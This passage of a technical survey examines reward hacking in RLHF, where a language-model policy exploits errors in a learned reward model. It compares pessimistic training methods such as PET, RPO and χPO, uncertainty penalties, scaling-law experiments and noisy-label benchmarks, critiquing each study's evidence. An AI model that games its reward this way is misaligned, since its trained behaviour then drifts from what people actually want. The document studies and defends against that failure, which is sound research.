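UARM did best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the first two. The measure combines how good the predictions are with how good the uncertainty estimate is, and every method chose a different half, so the table doesn't show how much each of these two qualities contributed.

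Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the experiments they report test only the reward model. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that the intervals may become unreliable when the policy's responses move far from the training data. The best evidence that uncertainty estimates improve trained language models still comes from the older ensemble experiments.

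### Contested answers and unknown ones

Penalising uncertainty makes sense when the reward is unknown, but mean-variance and quantile models can also assign high uncertainty to answers that people know well but disagree about. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan. Half the raters score a blunt answer at 3 and half at −1, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 4. Everyone scores a vague answer at 0.2. Subtracting variance/(2β) with β = 1 lowers the blunt answer's score to −1, so the policy learns to be vague.

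More ratings would not reduce the blunt answer's penalty if it is based on the variance of people's opinions, because that variance stays at 4. But with 1,000 ratings, the variance of the estimated mean is only 0.004, so a penalty based on epistemic uncertainty would leave the answer's reward close to 1.

The opposite error is also possible, because a learned variance is itself a prediction. A new kind of response can receive a low variance because it resembles responses on which raters agreed. The penalty is then larger for a familiar answer that raters dispute than for the unfamiliar one. UARM can make both errors, since its intervals must cover individual ratings and therefore widen wherever raters disagree.

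*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) deliberately lowers the weight of a reward when annotators' ratings vary, as well as when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value. In small grid worlds, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed close to zero with 10–30% noise in the annotations. The method assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. This assumption fits the experiments, in which three simulated annotators give noisy ratings, but it is doubtful when real people want different things.

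A team may still have good reasons to avoid contested answers, for example when a strong dislike does more harm than a strong liking does good. This means weighing one group's preferences against another's, and a team that applies a variance penalty does so without choosing the weights. If the two variances are kept separate, the team can penalise missing evidence and decide separately how to handle disagreement. If a model outputs only one combined figure, collecting more ratings of the same response helps to distinguish missing evidence from disagreement.

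## Optimising against the worst plausible reward

A team can search directly for the lowest reward that still explains the labels, instead of estimating how uncertain each reward is and subtracting a penalty. Training then becomes a game in which the policy is updated to raise its reward and the reward model is updated to lower it, with a loss for every label the reward model explains badly. Pessimistic MLE is similar, but it allows any reward inside a confidence set and none outside it. A loss is easier to use with neural networks than this hard constraint, because gradient descent can trade it off against the rest of the objective.

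### What each side of the game does

The objective, called a minimax objective, is

minimum over rewards r of the maximum over policies π of [average r under π − average r under the reference policy] + w · (label loss of r).

The bracketed term is the policy's advantage over the reference policy. Without the subtraction, the reward model could lower every score by the same constant without changing the label loss, because labels depend only on differences between scores. The label loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the weight w controls how strongly the objective penalises a poor fit to the labels.

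In the earlier example, response A beat response B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and response C beat B in 3 of 4. The table shows the game's solution for these labels, with B as the reference response and the loss summed over all 1,004 comparisons.

| w | Reward of A over B | Reward of C over B | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.97 | C always |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | C 60%, A 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | C 6%, A 94% |
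| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | C 0.1%, A 10%, B 90% |

When w is too large, the reward stays close to the maximum likelihood estimate, and the policy picks C based on four labels. As w falls, the reward model lowers C's reward first, because so few labels constrain it. It stops once C ties with A, since the policy could switch to A if C's reward fell any further. When w is too small, even 1,000 comparisons don't stop the reward model from lowering A's reward too, and the policy mostly stays with the reference response.

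### PET: lowering whatever scores best

Training two neural networks against each other is unstable because each has to keep adapting to the other. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) avoids training a policy during the game between policy and reward model. Its method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), instead uses best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. No other way of choosing from the same sample can get a higher score from that model, so the policy's side of the game needs no training. PET has six steps.

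1. Fit a reward model to the labels in the usual way.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample 64 responses from a model fine-tuned on example answers, and keep the highest scorer.
3. Sample one response from the reference policy, which is the same model with less randomness.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower the kept response's score relative to the reference response's, while also reducing w times the label loss.
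5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the updated reward model, for one pass through the data.
6. Train a policy on the finished reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues set w to 10. Suppose the kept response is labelled as preferred to the reference response. Step 4 pushes the reward gap between them down with a strength of 1, while the label pushes it up with a strength of 10 times one minus the label's predicted probability. These balance when that probability is 90%, so the gap stops at 2.2 instead of growing without limit. If no label includes the kept response, only its resemblance to labelled responses keeps its score up.

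The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. All the policies and reward models had one billion parameters, and a larger language model judged whether each generated summary was better than the human one. The next table gives the win rates for best-of-n sampling.

| Responses sampled | Ordinary reward | PET reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
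| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the gain from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 responses, but the gain falls to 2.6 points with 128. The ordinary reward also improved or held steady as the sample grew, so this test shows no overoptimisation for PET to prevent.

Training with PPO is a harder test, because it can move the policy much further.

| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
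|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET reward | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the PET reward did not. The PET policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9 for PPO with the ordinary reward and a penalty. This is good evidence that PET removed the errors PPO would have exploited. But 40.8% is barely above 40.2%, so PET replaced the KL penalty here without clearly improving on it.

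Xu and colleagues also offer a guarantee that PET's policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof seems to have a gap, because it treats the final reward as the worst one for the final policy, while PET looks for the reward that is worst when the policy can still adapt to it. With w = 1 in the earlier table, A and C tie, so a policy trained on that reward might always choose C. A reward that gave C a lower score would be worse for that policy than the reward with w = 1.

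### A supervised loss that does the opponent's work

A KL penalty closes this gap because it gives each reward a single best policy. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty in the game and uses it to remove the reward model in a three-step derivation.

1. If any mixture of two allowed rewards is also allowed, it doesn't matter which player moves first. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the usual one, and its average penalised reward is β · log Z(x). The game becomes a search for the reward that minimises the average of β · log Z(x) − r(x, y₀), plus w times the label loss, where y₀ is a baseline response.
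2. Substituting DPO's formula for r(x, y₀) cancels the log Z terms, so the first part becomes the average of −β · log(π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)).
3. Dropping constants and dividing by w leaves

loss = DPO loss − (β/w) · average of log π(y₀|x).

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for training a model on example answers. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), combines DPO with imitation of those responses.

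Suppose the possible responses are a, b and c, and the only label marks a as better than b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the policy never produces b, however it divides its answers between a and c. The policy might therefore produce c half the time, although nobody has judged c. The supervised term breaks this tie in favour of a, and would do so even if c were the best response. If the label were flipped, the term would train the policy to imitate the worse response.

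They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters with w = 200 and had GPT-4 compare the results with DPO's. RPO won 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, but that is too few comparisons to clearly distinguish either figure from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO also kept the probability of preferred responses much higher during training, but its extra term directly rewards this.

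The condition on mixtures in step 1 holds for linear rewards but generally not for the policies that a language model can represent. Huang and colleagues prove that without this condition, DPO with a supervised loss can fail even when the data cover a good policy well.

### Why a chi-squared penalty resists rare responses

Their alternative, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes the formula inside DPO's loss. Write z for the density ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). DPO scores a response as β · log z, while χPO scores it as

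β · (z + log z),

and limits how large the difference between two scores can get. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, and the new z comes from a χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula that turns a policy into a reward then no longer applies.

Under the KL penalty, a response with a density ratio of 500, as in the earlier coverage example, must have a reward higher than that of a response with a ratio of 1 by β · log 500, or about 6.2β. Under the combined penalty, the difference must be about 505β. With β = 0.1, these differences are 0.62 and 50.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error in the reward model can produce a difference of 0.62 but not one of 50.5.

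Common responses are affected much less. The next table shows how often the best policy produces a response whose learned reward is 1 higher than every other response's, again with β = 0.1.

| Share under the reference policy | Share with KL only | Share with KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.9% |

In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labels. One has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, like all the remaining responses. The dataset may well contain neither rare response, in which case the fitted reward can swap their values. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO then gives the rare response with zero reward 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% for χPO. A larger β would prevent this failure, but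 they also construct a harder case in which DPO fails for every value of β.

χPO also needs a suitable β. Its error bound includes one term that grows with β, because a strong penalty underrates good policies, and another that grows as β shrinks, because a weak penalty lets errors through. The ideal value depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

In their experiment on TL;DR, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

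| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the first row, the methods did about equally well. χPO tolerated long training and a badly chosen β better than DPO did. Some of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, because a given β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

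χPO's guarantee assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid having to know where the responses came from. They split the data into separate parts, train a DPO-style policy on each, and combine the policies by a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. Their guarantee requires coverage of only one good policy, but it applies to problems small enough to treat every response separately. Ahmed, Wang and Wang also optimise for the worst reward in a set that depends on the data, and show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model can produce the resulting policy.

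### How the methods compare

Xu and colleagues compared PET followed by PPO with the other methods on TL;DR and on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. The IMDB task was to continue a review in a positive tone. The model that had produced the preference labels also scored the results, so the score is the true reward. The figures are averages over two runs.

| Method | TL;DR win rate against human summaries | Win rate of PET with PPO against this method | IMDB score |
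|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.5% | 57.2% | 92.0 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 51.2% | 95.0 |
| RPO | 33.6% | 62.0% | 93.1 |
| χPO | 38.2% | 55.0% | 93.0 |
| PET with PPO | 41.4% | – | 96.1 |

PET with PPO has the highest averages, but it barely beat DPO when a judge compared their summaries. On IMDB it scored 98.3 in the first run, so its average implies a score of about 93.9 in the second, below DPO. RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, contrary to Liu and colleagues' results. Xu and colleagues used the published code for RPO, and its settings may not suit these tasks. The comparison used small models and two runs, so it doesn't establish which method is best.

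### When there is no reward to lower

PET, RPO and χPO all assume the Bradley-Terry model. When people's preferences form a cycle, the learner has to estimate win rates between responses instead. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that a policy can exploit errors in a preference model just as it can in a reward model. They propose pessimistic objectives that provably resist such errors, with two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

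In this setting, it is not enough for the data to cover one good policy. Huang and colleagues prove this by constructing two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In both, the data cover an equilibrium policy well. Yet for any algorithm and any number of labels, in at least one of the problems some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

They also adapt χPO to this setting. The method fits a model of the win rates and then improves the policy over many rounds. Each round rewards responses that beat the previous round's policy and applies the χ² penalty. The method does well if every policy has a strong opponent that the data cover. This requires more than covering one good policy, but less than covering every possible opponent. The method also avoids searching for the worst preference model in a confidence set, which would be impractical for a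 language model.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A system can also apply pessimism after training, during best-of-N selection, where a larger N can make the chosen responses worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses. It needs only prompts and the language model's own answers to them, with no preference labels. The small network predicts well for responses like those it has seen and badly for others, so its prediction error measures unfamiliarity. The system then picks the response with the highest value of

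reward − λ · prediction error.

The name "caution" refers to curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations where such a network predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers.

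| Test | Reward only, best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty largely prevented the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. Surprisingly, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar response (last column) did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. On those two, using the reward model at N = 512 was worse than not using one, so the results mainly show the value of choosing typical answers. Choosing typical answers may work for questions with one right answer, which a competent model will often reach in similar ways. It seems less promising for essays, where the most typical response is rarely the best.

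The choice of features also mattered. When the small network instead learned to predict the output of a random network, as is standard in curiosity research, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

### Good responses that pessimism rejects

All of these methods also reject some good but unusual responses. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general trade-off, in which pessimism reduces overestimates but causes more underestimates. These underestimates matter when the best response is underrated.

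In the χ² calculation with β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand gets a share of only 0.9%, whether its learned reward is correct or mistaken. An unusually clear explanation that the reference policy rarely produces would therefore remain rare after training.

Labels can correct this only if the penalty depends on them. In the minimax game, each new label in favour of C increases the penalty for lowering C's reward. The KL and χ² penalties depend on how often the reference policy produces a response, not on how many people have judged it. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a team without better information can shrink β in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many labels would reduce β from 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the clear explanation's share to about 10%. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* describes penalties for distance from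 the existing policy as a special case of penalties for uncertainty, and the broader class can make finer distinctions.

PET provides some direct evidence of over-pessimism. Its best policy was so far from the reference policy that an ordinary KL penalty would have ruled it out, and adding that penalty to the PET reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise selection rules that keep the whole distribution of chosen responses close to the original model. Their own penalty can also be too pessimistic, because it penalises unfamiliar responses and a correct but novel solution will look unfamiliar.

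Collecting labels on unusual responses that look promising would reduce the need for pessimism. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this, so a team has to set the penalty's strength by testing policies on fresh human judgements. Testing them on the learned reward would favour the weakest penalty, because the least restrained policy scores highest on it.

### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

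In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution during offline training can increase reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K.

They measure damage by dividing the learned reward and the true accuracy each by its starting value, then adding up the amounts by which the learned reward exceeds the accuracy. The damage was 31 with β = 0.31, 43 with β = 1.00 and 146 with β = 2.38. Their explanation is that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. The less varied policy then supposedly produces responses on which the reward models disagree, and further training exploits the disagreement.

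The measurements give this explanation little support. The three versions had nearly identical entropies, at about 0.81 to 0.82. During the later training, entropy rose slightly in the version with the highest β, which should have been the most compressed. The paper's theory is also inconsistent, stating that entropy falls or stays level as β rises while the appendix derives the opposite. The derivation agrees with the formula for the best policy, in which a higher β flattens the effect of the reward. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but this could have other causes.

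The link between β and damage is also uncertain. Three values would appear in increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The penalty in the later training also grew with β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of offline caution from the effect of the larger penalty.

The damage measure also has problems. It excludes the periods when the learned reward was behind true accuracy, which made up most of the training. With the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million, probably because dividing by a starting reward close to zero inflated every change. Even the lowest β was about six times the 0.05 that Huang and colleagues treat as standard for DPO.

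Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three settings and one family of models are too few to generalise from. They still recommend keeping β below 1.08. They get this threshold by fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to three points, and that curve would pass through almost any increasing set of values. A fairer test would use the same penalty for all versions in the later training, repeat each run several times and report accuracy directly.

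## How the methods are tested

How well a method seems to work depends on what researchers measure. RE-PO, for example, beat DPO in its developers' tests but not in a later comparison that used a different judge, different models and fixed settings. Researchers use five main kinds of test.

| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in a synthetic problem | Whether a method works when its assumptions hold | Researchers can build a problem that suits the method |
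| Accuracy on held-out labels | Whether a reward model predicts people's choices | The labels contain errors, and a trained policy writes different responses |
| Reward-model benchmark | Whether a reward model ranks checked responses correctly | A high score may not lead to a good policy |
| Win rate judged by people or models | Whether a judge prefers the trained policy's responses | The judge may share the reward model's biases |
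| True reward on tasks with checkable answers | Whether training improved real performance | These tasks need human judgement least |

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. Regret can be measured when the true reward is known, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation of the flattery example. The true reward is also known for school mathematics problems, but a team with an answer key has little need for a reward model.

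### A large reward model in place of people

Studying overoptimisation requires many measurements of true quality during training, and asking people for all of them is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model. Coste and colleagues later used the same four-step design to test ensembles.

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human labels, and define its score as the true or "gold" reward.
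2. Generate pairs of responses and always label the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The team made 100,000 such labels and kept 10% for testing.
3. Train smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. These had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and track both rewards as the policy moves away from its starting point.

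The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means an earlier decline. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5. The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

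If the proxies' errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, as in the opening section's example of overestimated rewards, the gold reward would never fall. It did fall, so the proxies must have made worse errors on the responses that optimisation favoured.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Choosing when to stop is also easier in such an experiment than in real training, where developers can't see the gold reward.

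The design has two other limits. The labels contained no errors, since the response with the higher gold reward was always labeled as preferred. The gold model is itself a learned model with flaws, so a policy that exploits those flaws counts as a success.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards instead of the usual averages, because averages miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most.

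Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clear rule for how the number of labels affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In this theory, the largest achievable gain grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, because M comparisons are enough to fully rank only about √(2M) responses, and the best of m normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. Going from 1,000 labels to a million therefore raises the largest achievable gain by only about 41%. The theory also implies that a team should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M.

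They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 labels. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a plain logarithm 99.0% and a straight line 57%. When they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, the figures were 95.1%, 95.4% and 54%. These results rule out gains in proportion to the number of labels, but they barely separate the two logarithmic formulas for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the square-root formula fit significantly better.

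Aouad and colleagues gave every prompt 300 comparisons and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset, with 600 labels, covered only two prompts. Some of the measured benefit of more labels may therefore come from more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

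### Simulated annotators in control tasks

Robot simulators supply an exact reward for every action, so researchers can write programs that label clips of behaviour with chosen kinds of error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark from such programs. Besides a perfect annotator, it has five imperfect ones:

- The random annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a rationality parameter α of 1.
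- The mistaken annotator identifies the better clip but records the opposite label 10% of the time.
- One undecided annotator declares a tie when two clips earn similar rewards.
- Another undecided annotator skips the question when neither clip earns much.
- The myopic annotator gives each step of a clip only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it.

B-Pref's "myopic" annotator gives the most weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight. An annotator with a low human discount factor η instead neglects what comes later, so B-Pref does not test the short-sightedness that DCPPO tries to correct.

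Lee and colleagues trained agents to walk, press a button and sweep an object into a hole. They scored each agent by dividing the total true reward it collected by the total collected by an agent trained on the true reward. Agents often performed poorly when annotators answered randomly or made mistakes, but not when annotators declared ties or skipped questions. On the difficult task of walking on four legs, agents learned better from annotators who declared ties or skipped questions than from the perfect annotator.

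The random annotator did damage even though the reward model assumed this kind of choice, so the problem must have been too few labels rather than a wrong choice model. Scarce labels may also explain why a 10% error rate did so much harm here, when language models tolerated about 30% random flips in the experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler. Another possible reason is that a control agent's early mistakes affect which clips the annotator sees next.

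*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to PEBBLE, a standard method for such tasks. The filter uses the ordinary loss on each label, which is high when the reward model gives that label a low probability. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold that adapts during training, reverses those whose loss exceeds 6.9 (a probability below 0.1%), and drops the rest. Before any labels arrive, RIME trains the reward model to reward exploring unfamiliar situations, so that the filter doesn't start from a random model.

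Averaged over five label-flip rates from 10% to 30%, agents trained with RIME pressed the button 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. RIME doubled the return for four-legged walking, from 209 to 416, but made almost no difference for a running cheetah (602 and 605). Label smoothing did not help in these tasks. With 30% of labels flipped, a two-legged walker trained with label smoothing had a return of 425, compared with 431 for plain PEBBLE and 741 for RIME.

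RIME needs more labels to stay robust as the flip rate rises. Cheng and colleagues supplied at least twice as many labels in most tasks once the flip rate reached 20%. With the number of labels held at 500, RIME's return on the walker task fell from 909 at a flip rate of 10% to 493 at 30%.

In a small test of RIME with people, five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written, yet RIME learned repeated backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. This is encouraging evidence that RIME can handle natural human errors, but it comes from one task and few labels. Some of the contradicting labels may also reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

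### When errors follow a pattern

People are more likely to confuse two similar clips than two very different ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated errors that depend on features of the clips, such as their similarity, and measured how well RIME performs with them. The table shows RIME's average return over five runs with 30% of labels wrong.

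| Which labels are wrong | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those on similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those on clips that differ in the force applied | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Those on pairs with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mix of similar clips and close predictions | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors were worse than random ones for the cheetah and the four-legged walker, but mostly less harmful for the two-legged walker. Returns varied between runs with standard deviations of roughly 70 to 230, so only the larger differences are reliable. At a 10% error rate, patterned errors lowered the return more than random ones in 83% of cases.

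These results are evidence against using an average error rate to predict harm. With 40% of the cheetah's labels wrong, RIME's return was 309 for random errors and almost zero for the mix of similar clips and close predictions. Random errors did more harm when a small vision-language model labelled images of a pole balancing on a cart. The model got 46% of the labels wrong, but the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's wrong labels were for nearly identical images, where mistakes matter little. Two larger models made fewer errors, but their errors did more harm than random ones at the same rates, though each of those results comes from a single run.

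The advantage of filtering is also less certain. Li, Kethireddy and Das compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. At least one of them beat RIME in 94% of the tests on the cheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. Only the cheetah result counts against RIME, although they treat all three as evidence against it. If the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time.

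Some of the simulated errors are harsher than human ones. When errors depend on close predictions, the program reverses every label in the affected group, whereas annotators who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. The experiments also use the agent's return as an indirect measure of how detectable errors are, but the return depends on both how many errors the filter misses and how much each one matters.

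Other conclusions fail when no single reward explains the labels. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) trained agents by comparing several attempts by the same agent and rewarding each attempt by the share of comparisons it won. With randomly flipped labels, this worked about as well as fitting a reward model. When they combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, the reward model always led to a policy that favoured one option, while their method found the intended mixture, a difference that testing with random flips alone would have missed.

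### Finding artificial flips and natural errors

Random flips are as common on easy comparisons as on hard ones, which helps a filter find them. Suppose the reward model has learned a reward gap of 4 between two responses. A correct label has a loss of 0.02 and a flipped one a loss of 4.02, so the flip is obvious. With a gap of 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and the filter can hardly tell the flipped label from the correct one. If natural errors occur mostly on close comparisons, a filter tuned on random flips will seem better at finding errors than it is.

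Some natural errors are easy to find, however. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and, for each pair, averaged the gaps between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. The average favoured the rejected response in about a quarter of the training pairs. In one of these, the annotator had preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test.

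GPT-4 then relabeled the validation pairs, which were sorted by average gap. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the pairs in the top group, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% in the bottom group. The reward models can therefore predict which labels GPT-4 will disagree with. But this does not prove that those labels are wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias, such as preferring detailed answers to short ones.

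Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. This is partly because they had selected labels that contradict the general pattern, and a model trained on such labels learns the reverse pattern whether the annotators were careless or sincere.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Errors in test labels limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If 20% of test labels are flipped at random, a perfect reward model disagrees with exactly those labels and scores 80%. In general, a model that ranks a share A of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of

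(1 − ε) · A + ε · (1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · A,

where ε is the flip rate. With ε = 0.2, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74% and one that is right on 80% scores 68%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 6, and a test needs nearly three times as many pairs to detect it equally well.

Even if no annotator makes a mistake, partly random choices limit the accuracy a reward model can be measured to have. In the earlier example, where annotators agree 73% of the time, each chooses the better response 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would score 84%. A reward model that scores in the low eighties on such data may have little left to learn from it.

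Random errors in the test labels shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two reward models, but systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, and this is the wrong choice for 20% of the test pairs. A perfect reward model then scores 80%, while one that only measures length scores 100%. Accuracy above the score expected of a perfect model may therefore mean that the reward model has learned the annotators' errors.

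Errors in the test labels limit the accuracy a method can score, and researchers can raise that limit by making the labels more reliable. When they inject flips into the data, they can leave the test labels clean, as Xu and colleagues did for flipping-aware DPO. With natural labels, they need to check each pair using several annotators, an expert or a question with a known answer.

### Judges that share the reward model's biases

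Win rates avoid the problem of old test responses because the judge evaluates what the trained policy produces. But the judge can also be biased. Suppose a reward model overvalues long answers, and the policy learns to write longer answers that are no better. A judge that adds 0.5 to the reward of the longer answer would prefer the new policy 62% of the time, so the policy would appear to have improved.

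A judge that shares biases with the reward model can overrate the policy, and this problem is worst when both learned from similar labels. The gold-reward design avoids it in one sense, because it defines the gold model's score as the true reward, but that score does not measure whether people would like the results. When GPT-4 judges a policy trained on human labels, its preferences do not define success, so any bias it shares with the reward model counts in the policy's favour.

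Adjusting win rates for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does, removes one known bias but leaves others. Using a judge from a different family of models helps if its biases differ. Human judges may still be misled by the same confident tone that misled the original annotators. People given time and reference material would provide better evidence by judging a sample of the responses, concentrating on those that changed most during training.

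### Does a better benchmark score lead to a better policy?

Training a policy for every candidate reward model is slow, so teams often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Early evidence on this practice was mixed. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that higher scores correlated with better best-of-N results in code and mathematics. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

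Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

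The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 led to similarly good policies, so the score could identify bad reward models but not the best one. Some top-scoring reward models led to poor policies because they started from a different language model than the policy did or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They report only the best checkpoint of each run, so their results leave out any decline later in training.

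The two uses plausibly differ because PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses of a kind that benchmarks don't contain. Best-of-16 selects from a fixed model's ordinary responses, which resemble those in the benchmark.

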